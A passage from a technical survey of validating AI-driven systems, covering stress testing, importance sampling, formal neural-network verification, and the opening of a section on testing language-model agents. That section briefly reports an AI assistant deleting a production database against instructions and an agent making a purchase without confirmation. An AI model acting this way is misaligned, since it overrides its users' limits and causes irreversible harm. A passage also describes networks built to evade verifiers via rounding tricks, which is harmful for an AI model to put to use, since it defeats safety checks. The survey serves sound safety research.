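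People easily confuse finding failures with estimating how often they occur. If a search algorithm runs 1,000 simulations and 400 end in a collision, the 40% depends mostly on how good the algorithm is at causing collisions. A better algorithm would raise it with no change to the vehicle. Conversely, an engineer can't learn which part to fix from an accurate estimate that the vehicle misses 1 obstacle in 20,000.

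Engineers learn more from failures that are likely to happen than from arbitrary ones, which are often too easy to find to be useful. For example, an oncoming car can always swerve into a self-driving car's lane at the last moment, and no software could avoid that crash.

### Adaptive stress testing

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, set out a method for finding the most likely failure. It works as follows:

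1. Testers build a simulator that contains the system and its surroundings. They decide which disturbances the search may control, such as gusts of wind or the movements of other drivers, and give each a probability.
2. At each time step, a search algorithm chooses a disturbance and receives the logarithm of its probability as a reward. The logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number, so unlikely disturbances are expensive.
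3. If the run ends in a failure, the algorithm gets a large bonus. If it doesn't, the algorithm gets a penalty equal to the miss distance, which measures how close the run came to failing.
4. The algorithm repeats this many times, mostly following choices that have led to high totals but also trying some that it has neglected.
5. It returns the sequence with the highest total.

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the failure sequence with the highest total is the most probable one. Suppose the bonus for a collision is 100. Thin fog (probability 0.05) and a dirty lens (0.1) have a joint probability of 0.005, whose logarithm is −5.3. If the vehicle then hits the crate, the total is 94.7. Dense fog (0.01) and a crate that falls off a lorry at the last moment (0.001) score 88.5, so the search returns the thin fog and the dirty lens. If the vehicle stops 3 metres short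 on a clear day, the total is about −3. Without the bonus, that harmless run would have scored higher than both collisions.

The miss distance matters because failures are rare, and an algorithm that received a signal only after a collision might run for days without learning anything. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) addresses the same problem with a "risk field", which scores the danger around a vehicle throughout the run. Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* mentions another option, in which the algorithm minimises a measure of how far the system is from failing, minus a multiple of the sequence's probability. This can be easier to optimise, but testers have to choose the multiple.

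The algorithm doesn't need access to the system's internals. Lee and colleagues' version controls only the seeds of the simulator's random number generator, so testers can use it on a supplier's software that they can't inspect, and they can replay any failure from its list of seeds. The search cannot rule out failures in parts of the simulation it never reached, including failures more probable than any it found.

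### The search for near collisions between aircraft

Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an approaching aircraft and tells them to climb, descend or hold their course. They defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search controlled how the pilots flew when they had no instruction to follow.

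The search covered 100 two-aircraft encounters, drawn from a statistical model of US air traffic and chosen because they were likely to bring the aircraft close together. With 2,000 simulated runs per encounter, it found a near collision in 18 of the 100 encounters. It also found one in 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, plain random simulation with the same computing time found none. These are success rates for the search, and near collisions are far rarer in real traffic.

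Some of the failures were of little practical interest. In several, a pilot accelerated violently towards another aircraft just as the two were about to pass. Real pilots would do this even less often than the model predicted, because ACAS X gives them warnings of nearby traffic, which the simulator left out, well before its first instruction. Making ACAS X react earlier would have prevented some of these near collisions but caused more false alarms.

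One three-aircraft failure was a real problem with ACAS X. The system coordinates aircraft in pairs, with each aircraft sending the other a message not to climb or not to descend. In rare cases, all three aircraft received contradictory messages, and the system instructed them all to keep the same climb rate while they flew towards each other. The developers already knew about the problem and were working on it.

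The same search can compare two systems by running them side by side and rewarding sequences in which only one fails. Lee and colleagues kept the ten highest-scoring sequences from each of 2,700 starting positions. Of these 27,000 sequences, 28 ended in a near collision with ACAS X but not with TCAS, the system it was to replace. When they reversed the roles, they found 39 in which only TCAS failed. The ratio of 39 to 28 does not measure the systems' relative accident rates, but ordinary simulations also favored ACAS X, which reduced near collisions by 17% to 54%. After each update to the obstacle detector, a manufacturer could use this kind of search to look for crates that the old version detected and the new one misses.

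### Importance sampling

Estimating a small failure rate by plain simulation takes many runs. If the true rate is *p*, a test of *n* runs will contain about *np* failures, and chance typically changes that number by √(*np*). The typical relative error is therefore 1/√(*np*), so an error of 10% requires 100 failures. For a rate of 1 in 100,000, that means 10 million runs. The zero-failure bound needs only about 300,000 runs, but it shows only that the rate is below 1 in 100,000. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) notes that testers would have to simulate billions of encounters when near collisions have a probability of one in a billion.

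Importance sampling reduces the number by running difficult conditions more often than they occur and then correcting for it:

estimated failure rate = (1/*n*) Σ *f*(*x*) × *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)

The sum runs over the tests. *f*(*x*) is 1 if the system failed under conditions *x* and 0 if it didn't, *p*(*x*) is the probability of those conditions in real use, and *q*(*x*) is their probability in the test.

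Suppose 1% of obstacles appear in fog, where the detector misses 1 in 1,000, and it misses none in clear weather. Its overall miss rate is then 1 in 100,000. Testers run half their simulations in fog, so they give each foggy result a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. In 200,000 runs, 100,000 are foggy and about 100 of those end in a miss. The estimated miss rate is 100 × 0.02/200,000, or 1 in 100,000, with an error of about 10%. Getting the same error with fog in only 1% of runs would take 10 million runs, 50 times as many.

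How many tests this saves depends on how many of the failures occur in the conditions testers focus on. The detector from the first section misses 1 obstacle in 200 in fog and 1 in 20,000 in clear weather, and half of its misses occur in clear weather. A million tests would measure its overall miss rate with a typical error of about 10%, whether they were plain tests or half of them were in fog. The tests with half in fog would measure the miss rate in fog much better, though. Testers could also reuse those results for the mountain road, where 20% of encounters are foggy, by changing the weights to 0.2/0.5 for fog and 0.8/0.5 for clear weather.

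### When the sampling distribution is wrong

If testers ran this detector only in fog, they would estimate a miss rate of 0.01 × 1/200, or 1 in 20,000, but the true rate is almost exactly 1 in 10,000. More tests in fog would make the estimate more precise without correcting it, because they would never include the misses in clear weather.

Adding a few clear tests doesn't help much. Suppose 99.9% of 100,000 tests are in fog. The 100 clear ones each have a weight of 0.99/0.001 = 990, and the chance that one of them ends in a miss is about 1 in 200. If none does, the estimate is again about 1 in 20,000, and the roughly 500 foggy misses make it look accurate to within 5%. If one does, the estimate rises to about 1 in 100. The average over many repetitions would be correct, but testers run the experiment once. A tutorial from Sandia National Laboratories warns of the same effect, in which a few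 huge weights dominate the estimate.

The ideal sampling distribution would contain only failures, each in proportion to its probability in real use. Testers would need to know the failure probability already to construct it, so they approximate it. In the cross-entropy method, they run some tests, shift the sampling towards those that came closest to failing, and repeat. Engineers have used this method for aircraft encounters. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, use an adversarial search to guide the sampling, and caution that probabilities from an accelerated test may be misleading.

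A search can also concentrate on one kind of failure and neglect others. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) lists this as one of the main difficulties, along with the rarity of failures and the huge number of ways a long simulation can unfold. If the obstacle detector fails both in fog and in low sun, a sampling method that finds the fog failures first may rarely test low sun.

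Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, limit the weights with a "defensive mixture". They draw a share *α* of the tests from the suspected danger zone and the rest from ordinary conditions, so no weight can exceed 1/(1 − *α*). With *α* = 0.5, a miss in clear weather counts at most double, instead of 990 times, and half the tests can still reveal failures that nobody suspected. The cap also let them prove an upper bound on the failure rate that holds for a finite number of tests.

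### Accelerated tests of cars and drones

Importance sampling became practical for whole traffic scenes when researchers trained the other cars to create difficult situations. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) started with recordings of ordinary driving and trained simulated drivers to decide when to make a dangerous manoeuvre. Most moments on a road are uneventful and the simulated drivers learn nothing from them, so the researchers removed those moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together. According to Michigan Engineering (2023), test vehicles then meet more rare events in less time, which makes testing much cheaper.

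A test of the method used a real automated car on highway and urban test tracks, surrounded by virtual traffic. The evaluation was between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster than testing in ordinary traffic. Weighting the results kept the estimated crash rate unbiased with respect to the traffic model, but not necessarily with respect to real traffic. Because the surrounding cars were virtual, the experiment couldn't test whether the car's sensors would detect real ones.

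*TeraSim* (2025) extends this approach to a continuous traffic simulation, in which several unlikely events can follow one another. The simulated traffic reacts to the car under test, so two cars with different software run into different failures. If the scenarios were fixed, a developer could tune the software to pass them.

Dietrich and colleagues tested their method on two simpler systems in 2026. One was a car that must brake to avoid hitting the car in front. They started with a set of distances and speeds that was supposed to be safe if the car could brake at 8 metres per second squared, then simulated a car that braked at only 3. In a reference run of 100 million plain simulations, 0.845% ended in a collision, and the collisions were concentrated in a small region at the edge of the supposedly safe set. When the number of tests rose tenfold, the gap between the upper bound and the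 true rate shrank almost tenfold with importance sampling, but only about threefold with plain sampling.

The other system was a simulated drone that had to stay between two heights. After a million tests, the upper bound on its failure rate was 1.38% with importance sampling and 1.43% with plain sampling, against a true rate of about 1.37%. The improvement was small partly because the model that predicted where failures would occur missed some of them, so the researchers drew only 15% of the tests from its predicted region. Both systems failed about once in a hundred runs, so the experiments provide little evidence about how the method would perform at 1 failure in 100,000, where it would matter more and the predicted region would be harder to find.

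### Whether simulated failures are real

All of these estimates describe performance in the simulator. DNV, which co-developed the method, states in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* that the result depends on a sufficiently realistic simulator and on the right frequencies for the operating conditions. Suppose simulated fog is slightly too easy to see through, so the obstacle detector misses 1 obstacle in 200 in simulated fog but 1 in 100 in real fog. The simulation could then put the overall miss rate just under the limit of 1 in 10,000 when the real rate is about 1 in 6,700. Running more simulated encounters would not reveal the error, because they would have the same unrealistic fog.

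Studies that repeat simulated tests with real vehicles have found that the results partly agree. In 2020, Daniel Fremont and colleagues simulated encounters between a self-driving car and a pedestrian, then staged some of them on a test track. About 60% of the staged tests that had been unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track, and more than 90% of those that had been safe in simulation were also safe on the track. These percentages are imprecise because few tests were run. In 2022, Andrea Stocco and colleagues compared a small physical car with a detailed digital copy. Some results carried over well enough to make a physical test unnecessary, but the two cars still showed serious differences in how they behaved and failed.

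This level of agreement is good enough for finding failures. A simulated failure that isn't real wastes one track test, and finding a real one is worth far more than that. In a 2018 study of past bugs in ArduPilot, a widely used drone autopilot, Christopher Timperley and colleagues found that most appeared under simple conditions that were easy to reproduce in simulation. The same level of agreement is poor for estimating a failure rate. If four in ten simulated failures are unreal and the simulation misses an unknown number of real ones, the estimate could be too high or too low, and the statistical error bars don't account for either problem.

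Aviation has tried harder than most fields to close this gap. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* describes how engineers built their model of air traffic from nine months of radar recordings across much of the United States. They then flew 279 scripted encounters with one version of ACAS X and used the results to correct the simulator. For safety, the aircraft always had to be able to stay well apart, so engineers could use the flights to check the simulated sensors, pilots and aircraft, but not to reproduce the near collisions the simulations were meant to study.

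A simulation cannot reveal failures that its designers' assumptions rule out. Lee and colleagues' simulated pilots always obeyed ACAS X after a delay of three to five seconds. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction that contradicted TCAS. No search in Lee and colleagues' simulator could have found that accident, because its pilots could not ignore the system. Real operation exposes some of these gaps. A nine-month trial of ACAS X with airline pilots in ordinary traffic showed that its traffic warnings and its tracking of other aircraft needed changes.

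Generative models can widen the range of simulated conditions. For example, a language model can turn the sentence "a crate falls off a lorry in fog" into a scenario for the simulator. Zheng and colleagues warn that such models produce impossible scenes and incomplete interactions, which can mislead testers and often have to be checked by people. They recommend adding explicit rules about physics and the relations between objects. These rules remove impossible scenes, such as a floating crate, but they don't add conditions that the model doesn't generate and the testers haven't thought of, such as the glare pattern of headlights in fog.

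Testers can at least measure how wrong the simulator is in the conditions they know about. If the obstacle detector misses 1 obstacle in 200 in simulated fog, 2,000 encounters in real fog should produce about 10 misses. If the real rate were twice as high, they would produce about 20, which is usually enough to distinguish the two rates. The same check in clear weather, where the detector misses 1 obstacle in 20,000, would take 200,000 real encounters.

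## Proving properties of a neural network mathematically

A mathematical proof can cover every distance in a range at once, whereas testing the obstacle detector at a few distances can't rule out that it misses a crate at a distance in between.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, define the task in general terms. Engineers choose a region *C* of inputs and a function *h* that is positive whenever the network's output is acceptable. A program called a verifier then tries to prove that

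*h*(*x*) > 0 for every *x* in *C*

For an image classifier, *C* usually contains every picture whose brightness values all lie within a small distance *ε* of those in a given test picture. The function *h* is the score of the correct answer minus the highest score of any other answer. Even a small colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 brightness values. If each can stay the same or move up or down by one step on the usual scale of 256 levels, *C* contains about 10^1,466 pictures, or infinitely many if values between the steps count.

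A verifier returns a proof, a counterexample (an input in the region that violates the condition), or no answer if it runs out of time. It is sound if it never returns a proof when a counterexample exists.

### A proof worked by hand

A very small network has two inputs and two hidden units, which replace negative numbers with zero:

*y* = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) − max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 0.6)

Suppose *x*₁ can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6 and *x*₂ anything from 0.1 to 0.25, and engineers want to prove that *y* is always positive.

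The simplest method, interval arithmetic, calculates a range for each part separately. The difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between 0.15 and 0.5. The expression *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 0.6 lies between −0.1 and 0.25, so its unit outputs between 0 and 0.25. The smallest possible *y* therefore appears to be 0.15 − 0.25 = −0.10, and the proof fails. But no single input can produce that value, because the smallest difference needs *x*₁ = 0.4 and the largest sum needs *x*₁ = 0.6.

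Splitting the problem into two cases avoids this mistake:

- If *x*₁ + *x*₂ is at most 0.6, the sum unit outputs zero, so *y* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, which is at least 0.15.
- If *x*₁ + *x*₂ is more than 0.6, then *y* = (*x*₁ − *x*₂) − (*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 0.6) = 0.6 − 2*x*₂, which is at least 0.1.

Every input belongs to one of these cases, so *y* is always at least 0.1. If the engineers had needed *y* to stay above 0.12, the same split would have given them a counterexample, such as *x*₁ = 0.5 and *x*₂ = 0.25, where *y* is 0.1.

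### Bound propagation and branch and bound

Interval arithmetic is the crudest form of bound propagation, in which a verifier computes bounds through the network one layer at a time. Better versions keep each bound as a formula in the inputs, so they account for both units depending on the same *x*₁.

In the small network, let *s* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 0.6. Between *s* = −0.1 and *s* = 0.25, the output max(0, *s*) never rises above the straight line (5/7)(*s* + 0.1), which joins its two end points. The difference unit always has a positive input, so it needs no such approximation. Putting the line in place of the sum unit gives

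*y* ≥ (*x*₁ − *x*₂) − (5/7)(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 0.5) = (2*x*₁ − 12*x*₂ + 2.5)/7

This is smallest at *x*₁ = 0.4 and *x*₂ = 0.25, where it is about 0.043. The bound is weaker than the true minimum of 0.1, but it proves that *y* is positive without splitting.

In a deep network, the slack from each straight line adds up, and the final bound may fall below zero even though the property holds. Branch and bound combines the two methods. The verifier computes a bound, and if that doesn't prove the property, it splits the problem by dividing the input region or by treating a unit's "on" and "off" cases separately. Each part has tighter bounds than the whole. The verifier drops the parts it has proved and keeps splitting the others until it has proved them all, found a counterexample or run out of time. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks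 Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the best tools still combine branch and bound with straight-line bounds, which they compute on graphics processors.

### Why some proofs take too long

Each unit that could be on or off doubles the number of possible cases, so a network with 300 such units has 2^300, or about 10^90. Most units in a trained network stay either on or off throughout a small region, as the difference unit did, so verifiers rarely have to check anywhere near that many cases, though they can't always avoid it.

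Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete for networks of this kind. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it, but no known method quickly finds one, or rules one out, for every network. The problem is hard because a network can represent a logic puzzle. Let the inputs *a*, *b* and *c* be 1 for true and 0 for false. The unit max(0, 1 − *a* − *b* − *c*) outputs 1 when all three are false and 0 otherwise, so it detects a violation of the rule "*a* or *b* or *c*". With one such unit for each rule, and others to reject inputs between 0 and 1, finding an acceptable input means solving the puzzle. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every puzzle of this type quickly, which no known method can do.

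The 2026 competition included 100 networks built this way, with up to 100 true-or-false inputs, and four tools gave the right answer for all of them. The theorem is about the worst case, so an engineer can't use it to predict how long a particular network will take to verify.

### Randomized smoothing

Branch and bound needs access to every weight and becomes slow on large networks. In 2019, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved a guarantee that works for networks of any size or design. Instead of using the network's answer to a picture directly, they add random noise to many copies of the picture and take the network's most common answer. Suppose the noise has a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*, the network gives answer A with probability at least *p*A, and it gives any other answer with probability at most *p*B. The most common answer then stays the same for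 every picture within a distance

*R* = (*σ*/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B))

Here Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability *p*. It is 0 when *p* is 50% and 1.28 when *p* is 90%. Distance means the square root of the sum of the squared changes in brightness, where full brightness is 1.

The proof uses the fact that moving a picture by a distance *d* moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by *d*. The old and new clouds overlap, which limits how much the probabilities can change. In the worst case, the probability of A falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − *d*/*σ*) and the probability of its closest rival rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*B) + *d*/*σ*). These two probabilities are equal exactly when *d* = *R*.

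Suppose *σ* is 0.25 and the obstacle detector answers "obstacle" for 9,100 of 10,000 noisy copies. Testers can be 99.9% confident that *p*A is at least 90%. The detector has only two answers, so *p*B is at most 10%, and *R* = 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.32. An attacker could change one brightness value by up to 0.32 without changing the answer. If the attacker spread the change evenly over all 150,528 values of a typical photograph, each could move by only 0.0008, about a fifth of one brightness step.

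The formula for *R* is a theorem, but *p*A comes from a statistical test, which here has a 0.1% chance of giving too high a value. Using more copies doesn't help much. If all 10,000 copies had been classified as "obstacle", the radius would be 0.80, and a million copies with the same result would raise it only to 1.09. Adding more noise increases the radius for a given *p*A but makes the pictures harder to recognise. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed detector, which has to run the network thousands of times on each picture before the vehicle can brake.

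### Networks that control a moving system

A proof about one output doesn't show that a vehicle will stop in time, because each command changes the network's next input. Reachability analysis accounts for this by tracking the vehicle's possible states over time. The verifier starts with a set of initial states, bounds the network's commands for all of them, uses the equations of motion to bound the states one step later, and repeats. If none of these sets includes a collision, none of the initial states can lead to one within the period covered.

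Suppose a network controls the brakes of a vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second towards a crate 40 to 42 metres away. At each step, the verifier proves that the network commands a deceleration of 3 to 4 metres per second squared for every state in the current set. The sets then develop as follows.

| Time | Speed (metres per second) | Distance to crate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 40 to 42 |
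| After 1 second | 6 to 7 | 31.5 to 34 |
| After 2 seconds | 2 to 4 | 26 to 30 |
| Stopped | 0 | 23.3 to 29.5 |

The vehicle always stops at least 23 metres short of the crate. In longer analyses, the sets can grow until they include collisions that could never happen. A verifier that stores speed and distance as separate ranges loses the information that the vehicle that braked hardest is also furthest from the crate. Interval arithmetic caused the same error with *x*₁. Most tools therefore use geometric shapes that preserve such relations.

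The table assumes that the network receives the true distance. If it instead receives a camera's estimate, and the error is never more than 3 metres, the verifier can allow for 3 metres on either side and still give a yes-or-no guarantee. But nobody can prove such a limit for a camera in fog. Developers can only measure how often the estimate falls within a given range, for example with conformal prediction, so the guarantee becomes probabilistic. If each of 20 estimates has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling outside its range, the chance that any of them does is at most 20 in 1,000, or 2%, even if the errors are related. The vehicle then stops safely with a probability of at least 98%. To reduce the risk to 1 in 10,000, each estimate would need at most a 1 in 200,000 chance of falling outside its range, and developers would have to show this for fog as well as clear weather.

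Reachability analysis usually covers a limited time. To show that a controller is stable indefinitely, engineers can look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling, like the energy of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. In the 2026 competition, verifiers checked 80 properties of this kind for a network that flies a simulated drone. They proved 68 and found counterexamples to the other 12. However, the simulation was a small neural network trained to approximate the motion of a drone in two dimensions. The proofs therefore apply to this approximation, and a gust of wind or a worn propeller could make a real drone behave differently.

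### What verifiers can handle

The annual verification competition gives all tools the same problems on hardware of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), ranked seven tools on 25 sets of problems. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 sets. In both years, the networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, and α,β-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois, won. In the main part of the 2026 competition, it settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94%. The table shows its results on some of the sets.

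| Network | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Text classifiers | about 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Wear of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Small photographs, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
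| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG16, large photographs | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG16, an image classifier from 2014, but left more than a third of the problems unsettled for vision transformers with less than a thousandth as many parameters. Transformers multiply values that all depend on the input, and straight lines approximate these products less well than they approximate a unit that is either on or off. Difficulty also depends on the size of the input region a proof must cover. In a set of problems about an indoor robot's camera, the proofs cover movements of only around a hundredth of a millimetre.

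The traffic-sign results are the most discouraging for the obstacle detector. The traffic-sign networks use only +1 and −1 for most of their weights, to save memory and power. Their designers tested them on photographs of German road signs, allowing small changes to every pixel, and no tool proved any property.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. One such network in the 2026 competition classified 83.5% of small photographs correctly, whereas ordinary networks get well over 90% of them right. For 66.0% of the photographs, α,β-CROWN could prove that the network's classification would remain correct after any change of up to two brightness steps per value. A network trained to withstand changes of eight steps classified only 57.2% correctly, with proofs for 35.5%.

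### Aircraft collision avoidance

ACAS Xu, a version of ACAS X designed for drones, is the best-known test case for verifiers. Researchers compressed its very large table of instructions into 45 small networks, each with 300 hidden units. Each network takes five inputs that describe the positions, directions and speeds of two aircraft, and selects one of five instructions, such as a sharp left turn or no turn.

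These inputs have a clear physical meaning, so engineers can write down what the network should do. One property is that when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network must not output "clear of conflict". Katz and colleagues wrote ten such properties in 2017. Four of them apply to all 45 networks and six to one network each, which makes 186 problems. At first, verifiers took between seconds and days for each problem, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 within the 116-second limit for each, often in a few seconds.

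A quarter of the problems ended in a counterexample, an exact pair of flight paths that developers can replay and correct. The 139 proofs cover every combination of distance, angle and speed in their regions, which no set of simulated flights could do. But the proofs are about single instructions, so they don't show that the aircraft will stay clear of another one when its sensors are noisy or the other aircraft turns unexpectedly. Engineers would have to study those cases with reachability analysis or simulation.

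### When a proof is wrong

Verifiers can have bugs. Zhou and colleagues trained 26 small networks to contain 206 known counterexamples that standard attacks could not find, so any tool that returned a proof for one of these cases had to be wrong. Three well-known tools did so, namely α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed because both used a software library whose code for layers that average blocks of neighbouring values was correct only when the blocks neither overlap nor leave gaps. Running both tools as a double check would therefore not have caught the error. The library's developers have since fixed it.

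When no tool can find a counterexample, the competition's organisers cannot tell whether a proof is correct. In 2023, Marabou returned proofs for the whole set of vision-transformer problems, but later investigation showed the result was unsound. In 2026, a tool called ACT returned proofs for all 200 problems in that set, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. The competition gave ACT full marks because nobody could show that it was wrong. ACT may be right, but it gave ten incorrect results on other sets, and the designers of the transformer set had removed most cases with known counterexamples.

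Computer arithmetic causes a subtler problem. Most proofs treat numbers as exact, but computers round them, so the order of operations can change the result. In standard computer arithmetic, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 is slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. When they allowed for a rounding error of one in a million, the number of incorrect results rose from 2 to 20 for one tool and from 55 to 437 for another.

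An attacker can exploit rounding errors. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect the precision and order of a computer's operations and behave differently on the machine where they will run. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. Someone has to design the network maliciously for the attack to work, so the risk is greater for a buyer than for a developer who trained the network in-house. For an ordinary network, a proof with a wide margin, such as the 0.1 in the worked example, is unlikely to fail because of rounding. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) suggests using quantized networks, which can calculate in whole numbers and so avoid rounding errors.

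A more general remedy is for verifiers to output each proof in a form that a separate, much simpler program can check. Some tools already do this, and Ladner and colleagues call it a long-term goal for the competition.

### Regions that nobody can define

A verifier needs an exact description of the inputs a proof should cover, and nobody can write one for "all images of a pedestrian in fog". Researchers usually substitute the set of pictures whose pixels each differ slightly from a test picture, but fog changes pixels far more than that. It might raise a dark pixel's brightness from 0.2 to 0.6, which is about 100 steps on the usual 0–255 scale, while the proofs typically cover changes of one to eight steps. A proof that a pedestrian detector handles every tiny change to a clear picture is therefore almost no evidence that it works in fog.

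Engineers can instead define fog with a formula. For example, they could replace each brightness value *b* with (1 − *t*)*b* + *t*, where *t* is the thickness of the fog, and ask for a proof that covers every *t* from 0 to 0.5. The region is large, but only one number varies, so the problem may be manageable. However, the proof would cover only this formula applied to one picture, whereas real fog obscures distant objects more than near ones and scatters the light from headlamps.

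Another option is to let a generative network define the pictures. One set of competition problems resembles the obstacle detector's task. A network turns a distance and four other numbers into a picture of a vehicle ahead, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier has to show that the estimate stays close to the original distance. In 2026, the best tools proved 8 of 21 such properties and found counterexamples to 12. A counterexample might mean the estimate was wrong, or that the generator had put the vehicle at the wrong distance. The proofs cover only pictures that the generator can produce.

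Even a perfect proof for each test picture does not cover the different pictures the vehicle will meet on the road. The 66.0% in the example above is an estimate from a sample, and it has the same weaknesses under distribution shift as any other test score. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) conclude in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that existing methods cannot achieve provable guarantees for such systems. They argue that a perfect model is implausible because failures of learned models are so easy to find. They propose proving statistical guarantees instead, such as an upper limit on a component's failure rate, and working out what these imply for the whole system.

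### Language models

Verification methods still mostly can't handle large language models, which have billions of parameters and use the same transformer design that makes small vision models hard to verify. Hai Duong, Thanh Le and ThanhVu Nguyen published *ZonoGPT* in September 2026 as a step towards verifying large GPT-type models.

Even a faster verifier would need a formally stated property to prove. Zheng and colleagues point out that a goal such as "do not harm humans" is too ambiguous to state formally, and that individual pixels and signals inside a network have no meaning that a requirement could refer to. Properties of systems that process text are also hard to specify because nobody can list every way of phrasing a request.

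Two text classifiers in the competition show what current methods can prove. One recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, and the other deals with medical questions. A language model first converts each sentence into a list of numbers. The researchers then reword the sentence in many ways, convert those versions too, and draw the smallest box that contains them all. The verifier has to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. In 2026, it succeeded for 418 of 1,080 boxes, and the others all contained counterexamples. Some of those counterexamples may not correspond to any real sentence, and an unusual rewording may fall outside the box. The proofs cover only the classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters, not the language model that produced the numbers.

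### The case for proof

Proofs are most valuable against a deliberate attacker, who will search a region for any input that fails, however rare. A statistical test that draws random inputs from the region would probably miss a rare failure. Proofs also work well for small networks whose inputs have a physical meaning, such as the network that predicts wear on aircraft parts. Engineers can require that a part in worse condition never gets a longer predicted life, and in 2026 seven tools settled all 62 problems about the network. A failed proof is still useful when it produces a counterexample, because developers then have a specific fault to correct.

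Verifiers are also becoming easier to build. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created a tool called Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It came second in the 2026 competition, settled 3,108 problems and gave no incorrect results. If AI keeps making verifiers easier to build, speed may become less of an obstacle than specifying what to prove.

Zheng and colleagues recommend verifying the parts of a vehicle or robot separately, because the whole is too complex to verify at once. Each part would have a statement of what it assumes about the others and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a more ambitious approach in 2024, which they call "guaranteed safe AI". It needs a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that the AI's actions meet the specification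 in that model. The proof would apply to the real world only as far as the model is accurate, and nobody has an accurate enough model of a busy street.

A more modest approach is to leave the AI unverified and prove something about a simpler component around it. The text classifiers have been proposed as filters that check requests before they reach a larger model. On a vehicle, a short rule could apply the brakes as soon as the distance to a stationary object falls to the stopping distance plus a safety margin, whatever the neural network outputs. Engineers could prove in a few lines of algebra that the vehicle will stop in time if the brakes work as specified and the vehicle has measured the distance correctly.

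## Testing language-model agents under repetition, change and pressure

An agent is a language model that carries out a task over several steps by using software tools. For example, an airline's agent might look up a booking, check the refund rules and send the customer's money back. Nobody can yet prove mathematically that a model this large will work reliably, so testers have to run the agent and see what it does. Most benchmarks run each task only once, which is not enough to show whether an agent is reliable.

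An agent can produce different outcomes when it repeats the same task. Developers usually let a language model choose its words partly at random. Even with that randomness switched off, rounding differences on a busy server can change one word and then everything after it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that, given the same request and policy, approves a refund in three of five attempts and refuses it in the other two.

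Errors also build up over a long task. If each step is right 99% of the time and one wrong step ruins the result, an agent completes a 50-step task about 61% of the time (0.99^50). To reach 90%, each step would have to be right 99.8% of the time. Agents can do better by catching their own mistakes. With 99% accuracy per step, an agent that repaired nine errors in ten would complete the task about 95% of the time. Pan and colleagues point out that agents built on the same model tend to fail together, so adding a second agent as a checker helps less than it seems to.

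An agent's actions have side effects. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case in which Replit's programming assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and another in which OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation. A test that checks only the final answer can miss such actions. It can also penalise an agent for stopping when it lacks the information to continue safely, though Pan and colleagues would count stopping then as a success.

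### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

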